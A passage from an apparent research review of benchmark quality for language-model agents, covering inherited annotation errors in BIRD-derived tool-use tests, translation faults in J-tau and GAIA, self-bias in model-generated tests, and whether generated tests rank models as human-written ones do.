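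Correcting the 100 questions raised the scores of twelve systems and lowered those of four. Relative changes ranged from −7% for SFT CodeS-15B to +31% for CHESS, and some systems moved nine places in the ranking. The ranking on the original 100 questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

Individual answers show why systems moved in different directions. Correcting only the SQL turned a fail into a pass for CHESS on 12 questions. In five of these, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, as in the hospital example. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of those five, so the correction turned its passes into fails. A system that had memorised BIRD's public queries would also benefit from their errors.

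### How much of this could be chance?

With 100 questions, a score of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points, and 12 of the 16 systems started within 9 points of each other. Their original order was therefore not very reliable, and a modest change in score could move a system several places.

But both sets contain the same 100 questions, so an unlucky draw can't by itself explain the difference between them. A better test is to count the questions on which each system's verdict changed. CHESS gained 26 questions and must have lost 7, since its score rose by 19. If gains and losses were equally likely, a net change of 19 among 33 would be 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the improvement is almost certainly real. SFT CodeS-15B, at the other end of the range, gained 9 and lost 13. That net change is less than one standard error from zero and could easily be chance.

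The rank correlation of 0.32 between the original and corrected sets is harder to judge. If a sample of 100 questions correlates with the full set at 0.85, two separate samples of that size should correlate with each other at roughly 0.85² = 0.72. The original and corrected sets share 52 unchanged questions, so they should correlate at least that strongly if they differed only by chance. The observed correlation is well below this, but with only 16 systems, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. So the corrections probably changed the ranking, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

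A system's rank can also depend on which parts of the dataset are corrected. Jin and colleagues made a version in which people corrected only the SQL, not the questions or hints. GSR ranks 3rd on this version, though it falls to 13th on the fully corrected questions. CHESS ranks first or ties for first on every corrected version they tried.

The ten systems that used GPT-4o improved by 11 points on average, and the other six by 3. Four of those six involve fine-tuned models, which may have learned the annotators' habits from BIRD's training data, although two of the four still improved. The corrections could also have favoured GPT-4o slightly, because the researchers revised them in several rounds with an agent based on o3, another OpenAI model. People made the final decisions, which should limit this effect but may not remove it.

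### What follows for Live API-Bench and VAKRA

Live API-Bench takes its questions from the development set that these researchers audited, and its filter keeps wrong answers as readily as right ones, so the benchmark very likely contains inherited errors. However, nobody appears to have measured how many reference answers in Live API-Bench or VAKRA are wrong, or to have rebuilt either benchmark from corrected BIRD data.

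If 37% of the 1,534 source questions are faulty, and faulty questions stay faulty after conversion, then roughly 23% to 45% of the 1,257 cases in the REST version are faulty. The source would contain about 568 faulty questions, and the conversion dropped 277 questions. If all the dropped questions were faulty, 291 faulty ones remain, or 23%. If none were, all 568 remain, or 45%. For SLOT, which dropped 869 questions, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use.

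The effects on scores don't carry over either, because they depend on the kind of tool. In the REST version, the endpoint usually contains the faulty SQL query. For the hospital question, the agent would call the endpoint, receive 5, report 5 and pass. The score would still reflect whether the agent chose a suitable endpoint, but the user would get the wrong number. In SLOT and SEL, the agent decides whether to count rows or patients, so a careful agent can fail, much as CHESS did.

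Some errors could do more harm after conversion. For a question about grades 1 to 12, BIRD gives text-to-SQL systems the hint that this means K-12, which wrongly includes kindergarten. A system that follows the hint can match the reference. Live API-Bench withholds BIRD's hints, so an agent that correctly excludes kindergarten can't know that the annotator included it.

VAKRA covers 62 domains, while BIRD's development set has 11 databases. Elder and colleagues say they also processed the much larger training set, so much of VAKRA probably comes from data outside these audits. Naik and colleagues check that an agent's answer agrees with the tool responses. This is a sensible way to catch invented facts, but an answer that repeats a faulty endpoint's error would still pass. Multi-hop questions are more exposed to such errors. If a quarter of endpoints were faulty, and the faults were independent,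 44% of two-call chains would include at least one faulty call.

Developers could answer much of this question by converting corrected data. Jin and colleagues have released corrected versions of Mini-Dev, and Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes BIRD-Platinum, a corrected version of the training set. The SLOT conversion needs no language model, so repeating it should take little compute. Running the same agents on the old and new tests would show how much the errors affect tool use.

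### Coverage gaps

A converted benchmark also inherits the limits of its source. BIRD, like most datasets of this kind, contains only `SELECT` queries, which read data without changing it. Every task in Live API-Bench is therefore a request for information. The agent never books, cancels or updates anything, so the benchmark can't test whether the agent would ask for confirmation first or accidentally place an order twice. Elder and colleagues point out that tasks that change data would need a safe, resettable database, which would make the test software considerably more complicated.

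Other gaps come from the conversion. The table pairs each with an invented question about California schools.

| What the agent never has to do | A question that would usually need it |
| --- | --- |
| Use the result of one query inside another | Which schools have more test takers than the average school? |
| Apply a condition within a calculation (`CASE` in SQL) | What percentage of schools are magnet schools? |
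| Combine conditions with "or" | Which schools are in Alameda or Fresno County? |
| Find and join the right tables | Which magnet schools have more than 500 test takers? |

The last question appears in the benchmark, but in SLOT and SEL the test software joins the tables before the agent starts. Elder and colleagues leave out nested and conditional queries because these don't break down into a single obvious sequence of calls. They describe the exclusion as a limit of the whole dataset, but the reason applies to SLOT and SEL and not to REST endpoints, which can run a query of any shape.

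The lost questions are not a random selection. Elder and colleagues also had seven models answer the surviving questions by writing SQL, and all seven did better on SLOT's questions than on REST's, by 4 to 11 percentage points. This is most likely because SLOT lost more of the hard questions. It may also have lost more of the faulty ones, since annotators have more chances to make a mistake in a longer query.

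### Inherited faults in J-tau

Applying the BIRD results to agent tests requires some inference. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese conversion of τ-bench, provides more direct evidence. It converts 50 airline, 114 shop and 114 telecom tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the policies, tools, databases and customer instructions. The team then replaced American names, addresses and airports with Japanese ones, changed dollars to yen and had people review the text.

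They also looked for tasks that had been faulty all along. They ran each airline and shop task three times with the model GLM-5.2 and examined those that failed at least twice. This turned up faults in 6 airline tasks and 12 shop tasks, or 11% of the two groups combined. The team didn't repeat the search for telecom, where a program creates the tasks and confirms that they are solvable. The faults include:

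- In four airline tasks, the customer's instructions don't settle the payment or refund method, but the reference accepts only one.
- A customer wants a flight of at most three hours including layovers, and the reference books one that takes seven and a half.
- A step needed for one shop task appears in the reference for the next task instead.
- One reference answer contains the wrong flight total that Vaghasiya and colleagues also found.

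A perfect translation would have preserved every one of these. According to Yano and colleagues, two other recent translations, BabelArena and τ-Multilingual, check that their tasks are consistent with the English originals but not that the originals are valid. Such a check misses errors in the originals, just as comparing tool calls with an SQL query misses errors in the query. The search for J-tau also misses some errors, because it starts from failed runs and so can't find a task that passes bad work.

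Repairing the tasks made a large difference for some strong models. On the six faulty airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5 of 18 runs (28%) in English and 14 of 18 (78%) in the repaired Japanese version, though this is a small sample. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, its pass rate fell from 95% in English to 85% in Japanese, so the switch to Japanese doesn't explain the gain. On the repaired shop tasks, the same model gained only 3 percentage points, and several weaker models did worse than in English.

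Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how τ-bench calculates scores. The software treats empty responses and badly formatted tool calls as technical faults. It retries them up to three times and, if the problem persists, leaves the run out of the average. The score is then

score = passed runs / (all runs − excluded runs).

Imagine a model that produces nothing in 80 of 100 runs and passes 18 of the other 20. It scores 90% instead of 18%.

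Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3 on the airline tasks even though it gave empty responses in half of its 150 runs. That was the highest score of the 11 models compared, 8 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its airline score fell to 28.7 and its telecom score fell from 98.7 to 52.0. Strong models rarely produce unusable output, so their scores changed much less. A developer who reuses the original software with translated tasks will inherit this scoring flaw even if every task is valid.

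### New errors from translation

A conversion can also break tasks that worked before. Yano and colleagues compared J-tau with a simpler Japanese version, which they made with the pipeline from SEATau, a translation of τ-bench into five Southeast Asian languages. This version had the corrected scoring but no localised names, human review or repaired tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol read each failed run and decided who was responsible. These are the results for GLM-5.2 on the shop tasks:

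| Outcome | J-tau | Plain machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 279 | 256 |
| Failed because of the agent | 23 | 18 |
| Failed because of the simulated customer | 36 | 14 |
| Failed because of the task or test software | 4 | 54 |

Four other models showed similar differences in the last row, with 6 to 8 such failures in J-tau and 43 to 56 in the simpler version.

The main cause was a mismatch between the tools' descriptions and their code. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel an order that was no longer needed. The translated description gave the permitted reasons in Japanese, so the agent passed the Japanese phrase for "no longer needed". The code accepted only the English phrase and returned an error. The agent tried again with the same phrase, got the same error and handed the customer over to a human, so it failed even though it had followed the instructions correctly.

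Names caused similar trouble. A customer called Daiki Johnson gave his name in Japanese script, but the database contained it only in Roman letters. The agent couldn't find him, asked about the spelling and found him on the second attempt. The run passed, but the mismatch added a step unrelated to customer service.

Some of the 54 failures must have been inherited rather than introduced by translation, because the simpler version still contained the 12 faulty shop tasks, which account for 36 of its 342 runs. The classification also depends on an LLM judge, and Yano and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts, though a fall from 54 to 4 is far too large to be explained by borderline judgements.

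J-tau localised more carefully, but its changes made 27 airline and shop tasks unsolvable or altered their character, so the team had to revise them. In most of these, the simulated customer knew only an email address or user ID in Roman letters, which was not enough to work out how to write the name in Japanese characters. In another, the customer lived about equally far from two American airports, and no suitable place lay between the Japanese airports that replaced them.

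J-tau's simulated customers also made more mistakes than those in the simpler version, often by ending the conversation too early. The simpler version gave its simulator general instructions in English. When Yano and colleagues did the same in J-tau, the simulated customer caused 12 of GLM-5.2's failures, down from 36, and the model's passes rose from 279 to 305.

An error inherited from a source dataset can do more damage after translation. τ-bench's prompt tells the agent to produce valid JSON, although it is supposed to answer customers in ordinary sentences. Kimi K3 coped with this in English and scored 88.9 on the telecom tasks. In Japanese, it often took the instruction literally, sent JSON to the customer and scored 67.0. Removing the instruction raised the Japanese score to 84.8, so most of the model's apparent weakness in Japanese came from that instruction.

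### Translated answers in GAIA

Translation can also make the reference answer wrong. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run calculations, and its grader compares the final answer with a short text. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) audited an existing machine translation of 165 of these questions into five languages. One question asks for a three-letter country code, and the answer is CUB, for Cuba, but the Arabic version had the word for a lion cub. The answer to a German chess question was left in English as "Rd5", although German players write "Td5" because their word for a rook is *Turm*.

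Some mistakes made questions easier. In a translation into German, the system wrote Italian instead and added the answer to the question.

The audit began with programs that looked for the wrong language, leaked answers and missing numbers. LLM judges then assessed one aspect at a time, such as whether the question and answer still matched. A linguist corrected each task, and another linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the result. Scores rose for every model and language, as the results for two of the three models show (in percent):

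| Language | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude Opus 4.6 before | Claude Opus 4.6 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 32.1 | 47.3 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| German | 47.3 | 63.6 | 49.7 | 66.7 |
| Hindi | 34.6 | 60.0 | 29.7 | 62.4 |
| Korean | 33.3 | 62.4 | 33.3 | 58.8 |
| Portuguese | 47.3 | 58.2 | 49.1 | 63.0 |
| English original | 66.7 | – | 79.4 | – |

The gains range from 10.9 to 32.7 points. Before the audit, GPT-5.4 seemed half as good in Korean as in English. Afterwards, its Korean score was only 4 points lower.

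Kim and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the original gap to errors in the benchmark. That seems right, but part of the gain after the audit could also come from changes in the tasks' difficulty. The reviewers edited at least 81% of the tasks in each language, and all of them in Hindi. Besides correcting errors, they adapted some tasks to local conditions, for example by moving an American road trip to Korean roads and replacing the reward for returning bottles with a local scheme. An adapted task may be easier or harder than the original.

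Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed, in either direction, on 67.9% of the tasks that reviewers had flagged for a mismatch between question and answer, and on 40.6% of those flagged for awkward wording. These figures don't isolate the effect of each fault, because many tasks had several faults and an agent can get different results on two runs of the same task. But they suggest that a team with little money for review should check the answers before it improves the wording.

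## Do generated tests favour the model that wrote or filtered them?

A test converted from an existing dataset can inherit the mistakes of the people who made the dataset. If a language model writes the requests or answers, the test can also pick up that model's habits and mistakes, which may favour the model if it later takes the test. Most careful measurements of this self-bias come from translation, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The few measurements on agents find a small or uncertain effect on average, with some large exceptions.

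### A model's rank on its own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. They define a model's self-bias as its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

bias_i = θ_ii − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{o≠i} θ_io

θ_io is the average rank of model i on model o's test, and n is the number of models. Rank 1 is best, so a negative value means a model does better on its own test.

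| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550. Claude, Gemini and GPT each come first on their own test, and Claude comes last on the other two.

The table averages results for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, with 200 texts for each language. Xu and colleagues chose languages the models know less well because all three models translate major languages almost perfectly, which leaves little difference to measure. Of the 12 combinations of model and language, only Gemini on Kurdish showed no self-bias.

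To separate writing from grading, the team also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program that rates translations without a reference.

| Self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model only writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| The model writes and grades the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading, and most of GPT's from the texts. But part of Claude's −0.550 reflects the self-bias of Gemini and GPT, which push Claude down when they rank themselves first. For this reason, Xu and colleagues describe the formula as a measure of relative preference, not of distance from the true ranking.

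### Why the writer has an easier time

One cause is that a model avoids texts it can't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts together with their translations, the average error score of the translations was 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the texts.

Self-bias remained even when the models wrote only the texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive style. Each model's texts, even on different topics, were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. In the less familiar languages, 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. A model translated its own garbled texts better than the other models did.

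The team then tried selecting for diversity. From each set of 200 texts, they took the 50 that overlapped least with the rest, using a measure of shared character sequences instead of the Vendi score. With MetricX-QE as the grader, self-bias was −0.170 for Gemini, −0.195 for GPT and 0.045 for Claude, compared with −0.207, −0.240 and −0.053 for random selections of 50. Selecting varied texts removed only about a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT. When the models also did the grading, selecting varied texts made no significant difference for GPT.

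This cause may matter less for agent tests, most of which are in English. When the three models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended English chat prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and −0.205 for GPT. But the other two models also ranked better on GPT's test than elsewhere, so that figure overstates GPT's advantage over them.

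### When the answer key repeats the model's mistakes

Translation has no single right answer, whereas most agent tests have a reference answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which are closer in that respect. Seven models generated tests to match two human-written ones, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Since a generated test may simply be easier, the team divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

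B = (model's score / average score, on its own test) − (model's score / average score, on the human-written test)

Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the average is 64%, and 60% on the human-written test, where the average is 50%. Dividing each score by the average for that test gives 1.25 and 1.20, so the model's self-bias is the difference, 0.05. Measured self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for general knowledge. A model that has memorised the human-written test can have a negative self-bias, because memorisation inflates its score on that test.

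Yuan and colleagues then changed one feature of the test at a time to see where the bias came from.

| What the model contributes | Mathematics | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the wording, by paraphrasing human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answers to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answers matter most. If a model writes a wrong answer into the answer key and gives the same answer when taking the test, it gets a mark that a model with the right answer loses. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators for the middle row, so that estimate also depends on o3-mini's tendencies.

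To reduce the bias, the SILENCER pipeline lets the generators share lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions and see each other's answers before settling the answer key. In mathematics, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the resulting tests lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the pool lowered it to 0.014. Across three subjects and two generation methods, the complete pipeline cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and used about 30% more tokens.

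Much of the benefit of pooling comes from each model writing a smaller share of the test. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven, each of which had written a seventh of the test. A model from outside the pool wrote none of it, so it remains at a slight disadvantage.

These results suggest that agent tests are most at risk of bias when a model supplies the reference answer and nothing independent checks it. When the answer comes from a database query or a program, the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found should mostly disappear. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have repeated their breakdown on agent tests.

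### Filtering by one model's success or failure

A model can also shape a test it didn't write if developers use its results to decide which tasks to keep. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate tasks. Both solve 40, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 20, and neither solves the remaining 20.

| Rule | Tasks kept | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every task | 100 | 60% | 60% |
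| Keep tasks that A solves | 60 | 100% | 67% |
| Keep tasks that A fails | 40 | 0% | 50% |
| Keep tasks that A or B solves | 80 | 75% | 75% |

The models are equally good, yet A leads by 33 points under one rule and trails by 50 under another. If developers require A to succeed, only tasks that A can solve count as solvable. Some solvability checks use a mixed group of agents, which is fairer to the models in the group but still discards tasks that only a model outside it could solve.

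Real effects are usually smaller because agents don't get the same result every time. If A had an independent 60% chance of passing each task on each run, its results on one run wouldn't predict its results on the next, so it would still score about 60% on the tasks left after filtering on one run. The distortion grows as a model passes and fails the same tasks more consistently.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested such filters on older language models. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that were easy for that model. Filtering with a stronger model made the remaining questions harder for nearly all the models. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored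 above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Scores fell especially sharply for models built on the same base model as the filter, and the ranking changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the remaining questions, so the comparison depended heavily on disputed answers.

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) applies this kind of filter to agents. In its pipeline, eight models write cybersecurity exercises for one another. An agent has to break into a small test system and find a hidden string. The pipeline discards any exercise on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview gets full marks. After this filter, technical checks, human review and a final selection, 66 of 169 candidates remained.

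A later version of the filter model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, is one of the eight models tested. It came third in the first round, with 6.36 points out of 10, so the filter didn't ruin its score. It might have placed higher without the filter, but checking this would require scores for the discarded exercises, which Guo and colleagues don't give.

### Measurements on tool-use tests

Guo and colleagues' results also allow a rough check for self-bias. In the first round, each model attempted six exercises by each of the eight writers. The average result on each writer's exercises is published both with and without the writer's own result, so we can calculate how each writer did on its own exercises. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the result is 8 × 4.28 − 7 × 3.97 = 6.45.

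On average, the models scored 6.52 on their own exercises and 5.77 on other models' exercises. Every model attempted every set, so differences in model ability and exercise difficulty cancel out, leaving an advantage of 0.75 points. However, this estimate is based on only six exercises per writer, and most of the advantage comes from Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. There is little sign of a wider advantage among models from the same company, since OpenAI's three models beat the other five by 2.0 points on exercises by OpenAI models and by 1.9 points on the rest.

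*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) measured the effect on many more tasks. In its pipeline, a model writes a goal for a set of real online tools, and an agent tries to reach it. From each successful attempt, a model derives a list of effects that any solution must produce, such as a particular value appearing in a result. A program then checks whether other agents produce the same effects. Models therefore write the tests, and a task is kept only if the first agent succeeds at it.

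The team ran 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. For the 17 models whose families had also written tasks, the average difference between their own family's tasks and the rest was only 0.5 points. Individual differences were much larger, as these success rates show (in percent):

| Model | Difference | Other tasks | Own family's tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
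| GPT-5.4 mini | +28.2 | 24.0 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | +25.5 | 46.4 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.4 | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | −7.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −18.5 | 41.8 | 23.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | −19.0 | 43.0 | 24.0 |

These differences aren't adjusted for task difficulty. If the GLM family wrote easy tasks, every model would do well on them, and GLM-5.1's 25.5 points would not be evidence of favouritism. Likewise, MiniMax may have written hard tasks. Difficulty affects the average less, but the Qwen family has more weight in it because six of the 17 models are Qwen models. Giving each of the ten families equal weight raises the average to about 2 points, with a standard error of about 5, so a moderate bias is still possible.

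Like Firefly, the test replays recorded results and returns an error for unfamiliar calls. This could also favour the writer's model family, because an agent that works like the one that made the recording is less likely to run into such errors. Human reviewers of one model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 cases that the program failed. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that they checked this strictness on only one model, so they can't tell whether it affects all models equally.

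*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) deals with difficulty directly. It presents RetailBridge, a test in which agents answer questions about a simulated shop by querying tables and searching documents. Three models wrote 560 questions each, and two others, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, checked them. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the ten models tested:

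| Model | Questions by Qwen3.6-Max | Questions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Questions by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.6 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| Average of all ten | 39.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on the questions it had written. Gemini 3.1 Flash did slightly better on Gemini's questions than on Qwen's, but most models found Gemini's easier, so relative to the average it did worse on them. After adjusting for each question's difficulty and each model's ability, the study estimated own-family advantages of +1.0 points for Qwen, −1.1 for DeepSeek and −2.8 for Gemini, none of them statistically significant. One weakness is that Qwen3.6-Plus, which was among the models tested, also graded all the answers.

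*SWE-Duel* (2026) provides a smaller comparison, in which coding agents write tasks for each other. On 14 tasks written by GLM-5.3, two older GLM versions failed 4 and 7, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 6. The older GLM versions had no obvious advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family, but 14 tasks are too few to detect anything except a very large advantage.

### Simulated customers and judges from the same family

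In tests like τ-bench, a model also plays the customer, and it might work better with an agent from its own model family. Yano and colleagues checked for this when they chose GLM-5.2 to play J-tau's customers. GLM-5.2 made no fewer mistakes as the customer when the agent was also GLM-5.2 than when the agent was one of two Qwen models. This is reassuring, but the check counted mistakes, so it could miss subtler help, such as phrasing a request in a way that suits the agent.

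Other studies show that the choice of simulator affects agents' scores, but not whether a simulator favours agents from its own model family. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 on τ²-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer and 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. None of the four agents compared was a Claude model, so the results can't show whether Claude simulators favour Claude agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) and Zhou and colleagues, who compared simulators with 451 people, each used a single agent model. A direct test would pair several agents with several simulators, including some from the same families, and compare success rates.

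The evidence of favouritism is clearer for LLM judges. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated conversations between agents and simulated customers on a seven-point scale. Opus rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents. Opus may have been generous to Claude, GPT-5.5 may have been harsh to it, or both. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

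*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) avoids that ambiguity by comparing a judge's scores with a program's. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 overrated its own tool calls by 0.012 on average, which was within the range for its ratings of four other models. But when it judged whether the calls were in the right order, it overrated its own by 0.172 and the other models' by at most 0.008. A small average bias can therefore hide a large one on a single criterion.

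### Reducing the bias

Using several generators has the most direct support of any remedy, though mainly from Yuan and colleagues' mathematics and knowledge questions. It works best if the generators come from different companies and contribute similar numbers of tasks. EvoProbe instead narrowed its generators in the second round to the three whose exercises the other models had found hardest, all of them OpenAI models.

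A separate grader removes the part of the bias that comes from a model marking its own work. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and excludes any judge from the same company as the model being scored. The exclusion made no real difference to the results. The paper credits the variety of the panel, but the judges may have had little preference for their own company's models in the first place. A separate grader doesn't help if the reference answer contains a mistake made by the model that wrote the test.

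Programmatic answers address that problem, unless the program just encodes an answer that the model worked out. But a model could still write tasks that suit its own way of working, even if a program grades them correctly.

The simplest precaution is to filter tasks with models that won't take the test. If that isn't practical, developers can publish scores for the discarded tasks, which would show how much the filter changed the comparison. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, instead compares model families that took part in filtering with three models that didn't. This comparison is harder to interpret because developers tend to pick strong models for filtering, and the two filtering families with elevated scores were already known for their safety training.

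The same problem affects comparisons of models that write tests. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the same families as the task generators scored 5.9 points higher than the others. Their lead was no larger on the model-generated tasks than on the rest, so they were probably just stronger models.

Reporting results by generator, as the RetailBridge study does, lets readers check for such effects. Kamiński and colleagues recalculated each model's score without its own family's tasks. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3 to 46.4 and from second place to third, while the rest of the ranking barely changed. But this method scores each model on a slightly different set of tasks. If GLM's tasks were easy for everyone, GLM-5.1 lost easy points that its competitors kept. Comparing two models only on tasks that neither family wrote avoids this problem but leaves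 a smaller test.

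## Do generated tests rank models as human-written tests do?

A generated test could match a human-written one by giving each model about the same score, putting the models in the same order, or exposing the same weaknesses. A company that requires a 90% success rate before launch needs accurate scores. One choosing between two models needs only the order, and a developer deciding what to fix needs the weaknesses. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which predicts full benchmark results from a subset of tasks, treats scores as harder to predict than the order, because any shift in difficulty changes scores even if the order stays the same.

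### Comparisons on agent tasks

Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, generated new tasks for τ-bench's airline and shop. Their pipeline has a language model extract the company's rules and estimate how likely each pair is to come up in the same conversation. It then picks combinations of rules and writes a customer request and database entries for each. Six models took both tests, with these success rates in percent:

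| Model | Airline, human-written | Airline, generated | Shop, human-written | Shop, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 70 | 51 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 63 | 43 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 55 | 46 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 53 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 40 | 31 | 48 |

The models rank in almost the same order on the generated tasks as on the human-written ones, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for the airline and 0.94 for the shop. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.94 less than 1% of the time. But every score is higher on the generated tasks, by 25 points on average for the airline and 13 for the shop. The gaps between models also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 18 points on the human-written shop tasks but by only 3 on the generated ones. This could matter to a company deciding whether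 the better model is worth a higher price.

Keren and colleagues published a newer comparison in 2026, using the tasks from their TASTE pipeline and a corrected version of τ²-bench. They tested six agents with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated customer and five of the same agents with GPT-5.2. Their published success rates give these averages and rank correlations:

| Tasks | Simulated customer | Average on original tasks | Average on generated tasks | Rank correlation |
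| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7% | 37.0% | 0.29 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 58.0% | 34.4% | 0.82 |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.2% | 44.5% | 0.37 |
| Shop | GPT-5.2 | 67.8% | 51.8% | 0.90 |
| Telecom | Gemini 3 Flash | 59.0% | 47.3% | 0.89 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 62.0% | 46.6% | 0.97 |

The telecom rows provide little evidence about human-written tests, because a program also assembled the original telecom tasks. In the other four rows, agreement ranges from weak to strong. With so few agents, even the low values are uncertain. For example, a correlation of 0.37 across six models is compatible with anything from moderate disagreement to strong agreement.

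The scores fell because Keren and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder, adding customers who give wrong information or demand forbidden actions, and decoy records such as a suitable flight with no seats left. An agent that handles ordinary requests well may handle these customers badly, so some of the reordering probably reflects a different skill rather than a faulty test. The tests show no obvious bias toward Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the tasks and checked that they were solvable. As an agent, it fell from joint first to fourth on the airline tasks when it also played the customer.

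The choice of simulated customer affects model rankings about as much as the choice of test. On the generated airline tasks, GPT-5.2 ranked first among the five shared agents when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and fourth when GPT-5.2 itself did. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.2, although the tasks are identical. Researchers who use only one simulator could therefore attribute ranking changes to the generated tasks when the simulator caused them, or miss changes that would appear with another simulator.

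*AgentSearchBench* (2026) examines a related problem, finding a suitable agent for a task. Search methods that use meaning or tool descriptions beat simple word matching on both synthetic and realistic queries, but all the methods scored notably lower on the realistic ones. Levi and Kadar's study also found that the ranking stayed the same while the scores changed.

### Comparisons on text questions

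Studies of ordinary language tests are less relevant to agents, but they cover more kinds of material. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) used six models both to generate data and to take the tests, covering three tasks with two datasets each and 200 examples per dataset. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) generated questions from the passages behind 12 existing question sets and tested 13 models. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities), and tested five models.

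| Study | Material | Rank correlation with the human-made test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Recognising what a user wants | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Rating how similar two sentences are | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Finding and classifying names in a text | 0.20 to 0.94 |
| Majurski and Matuszek | Questions on short passages, multiple choice | 0.91 |
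| Majurski and Matuszek | Questions on short passages, open-ended | 0.61 |
| Majurski and Matuszek | Six MMLU-Pro subjects, from textbooks | 0.83 |
| Gill and colleagues | DROP | 1.0 |
| Gill and colleagues | CondaQA | −0.3 |

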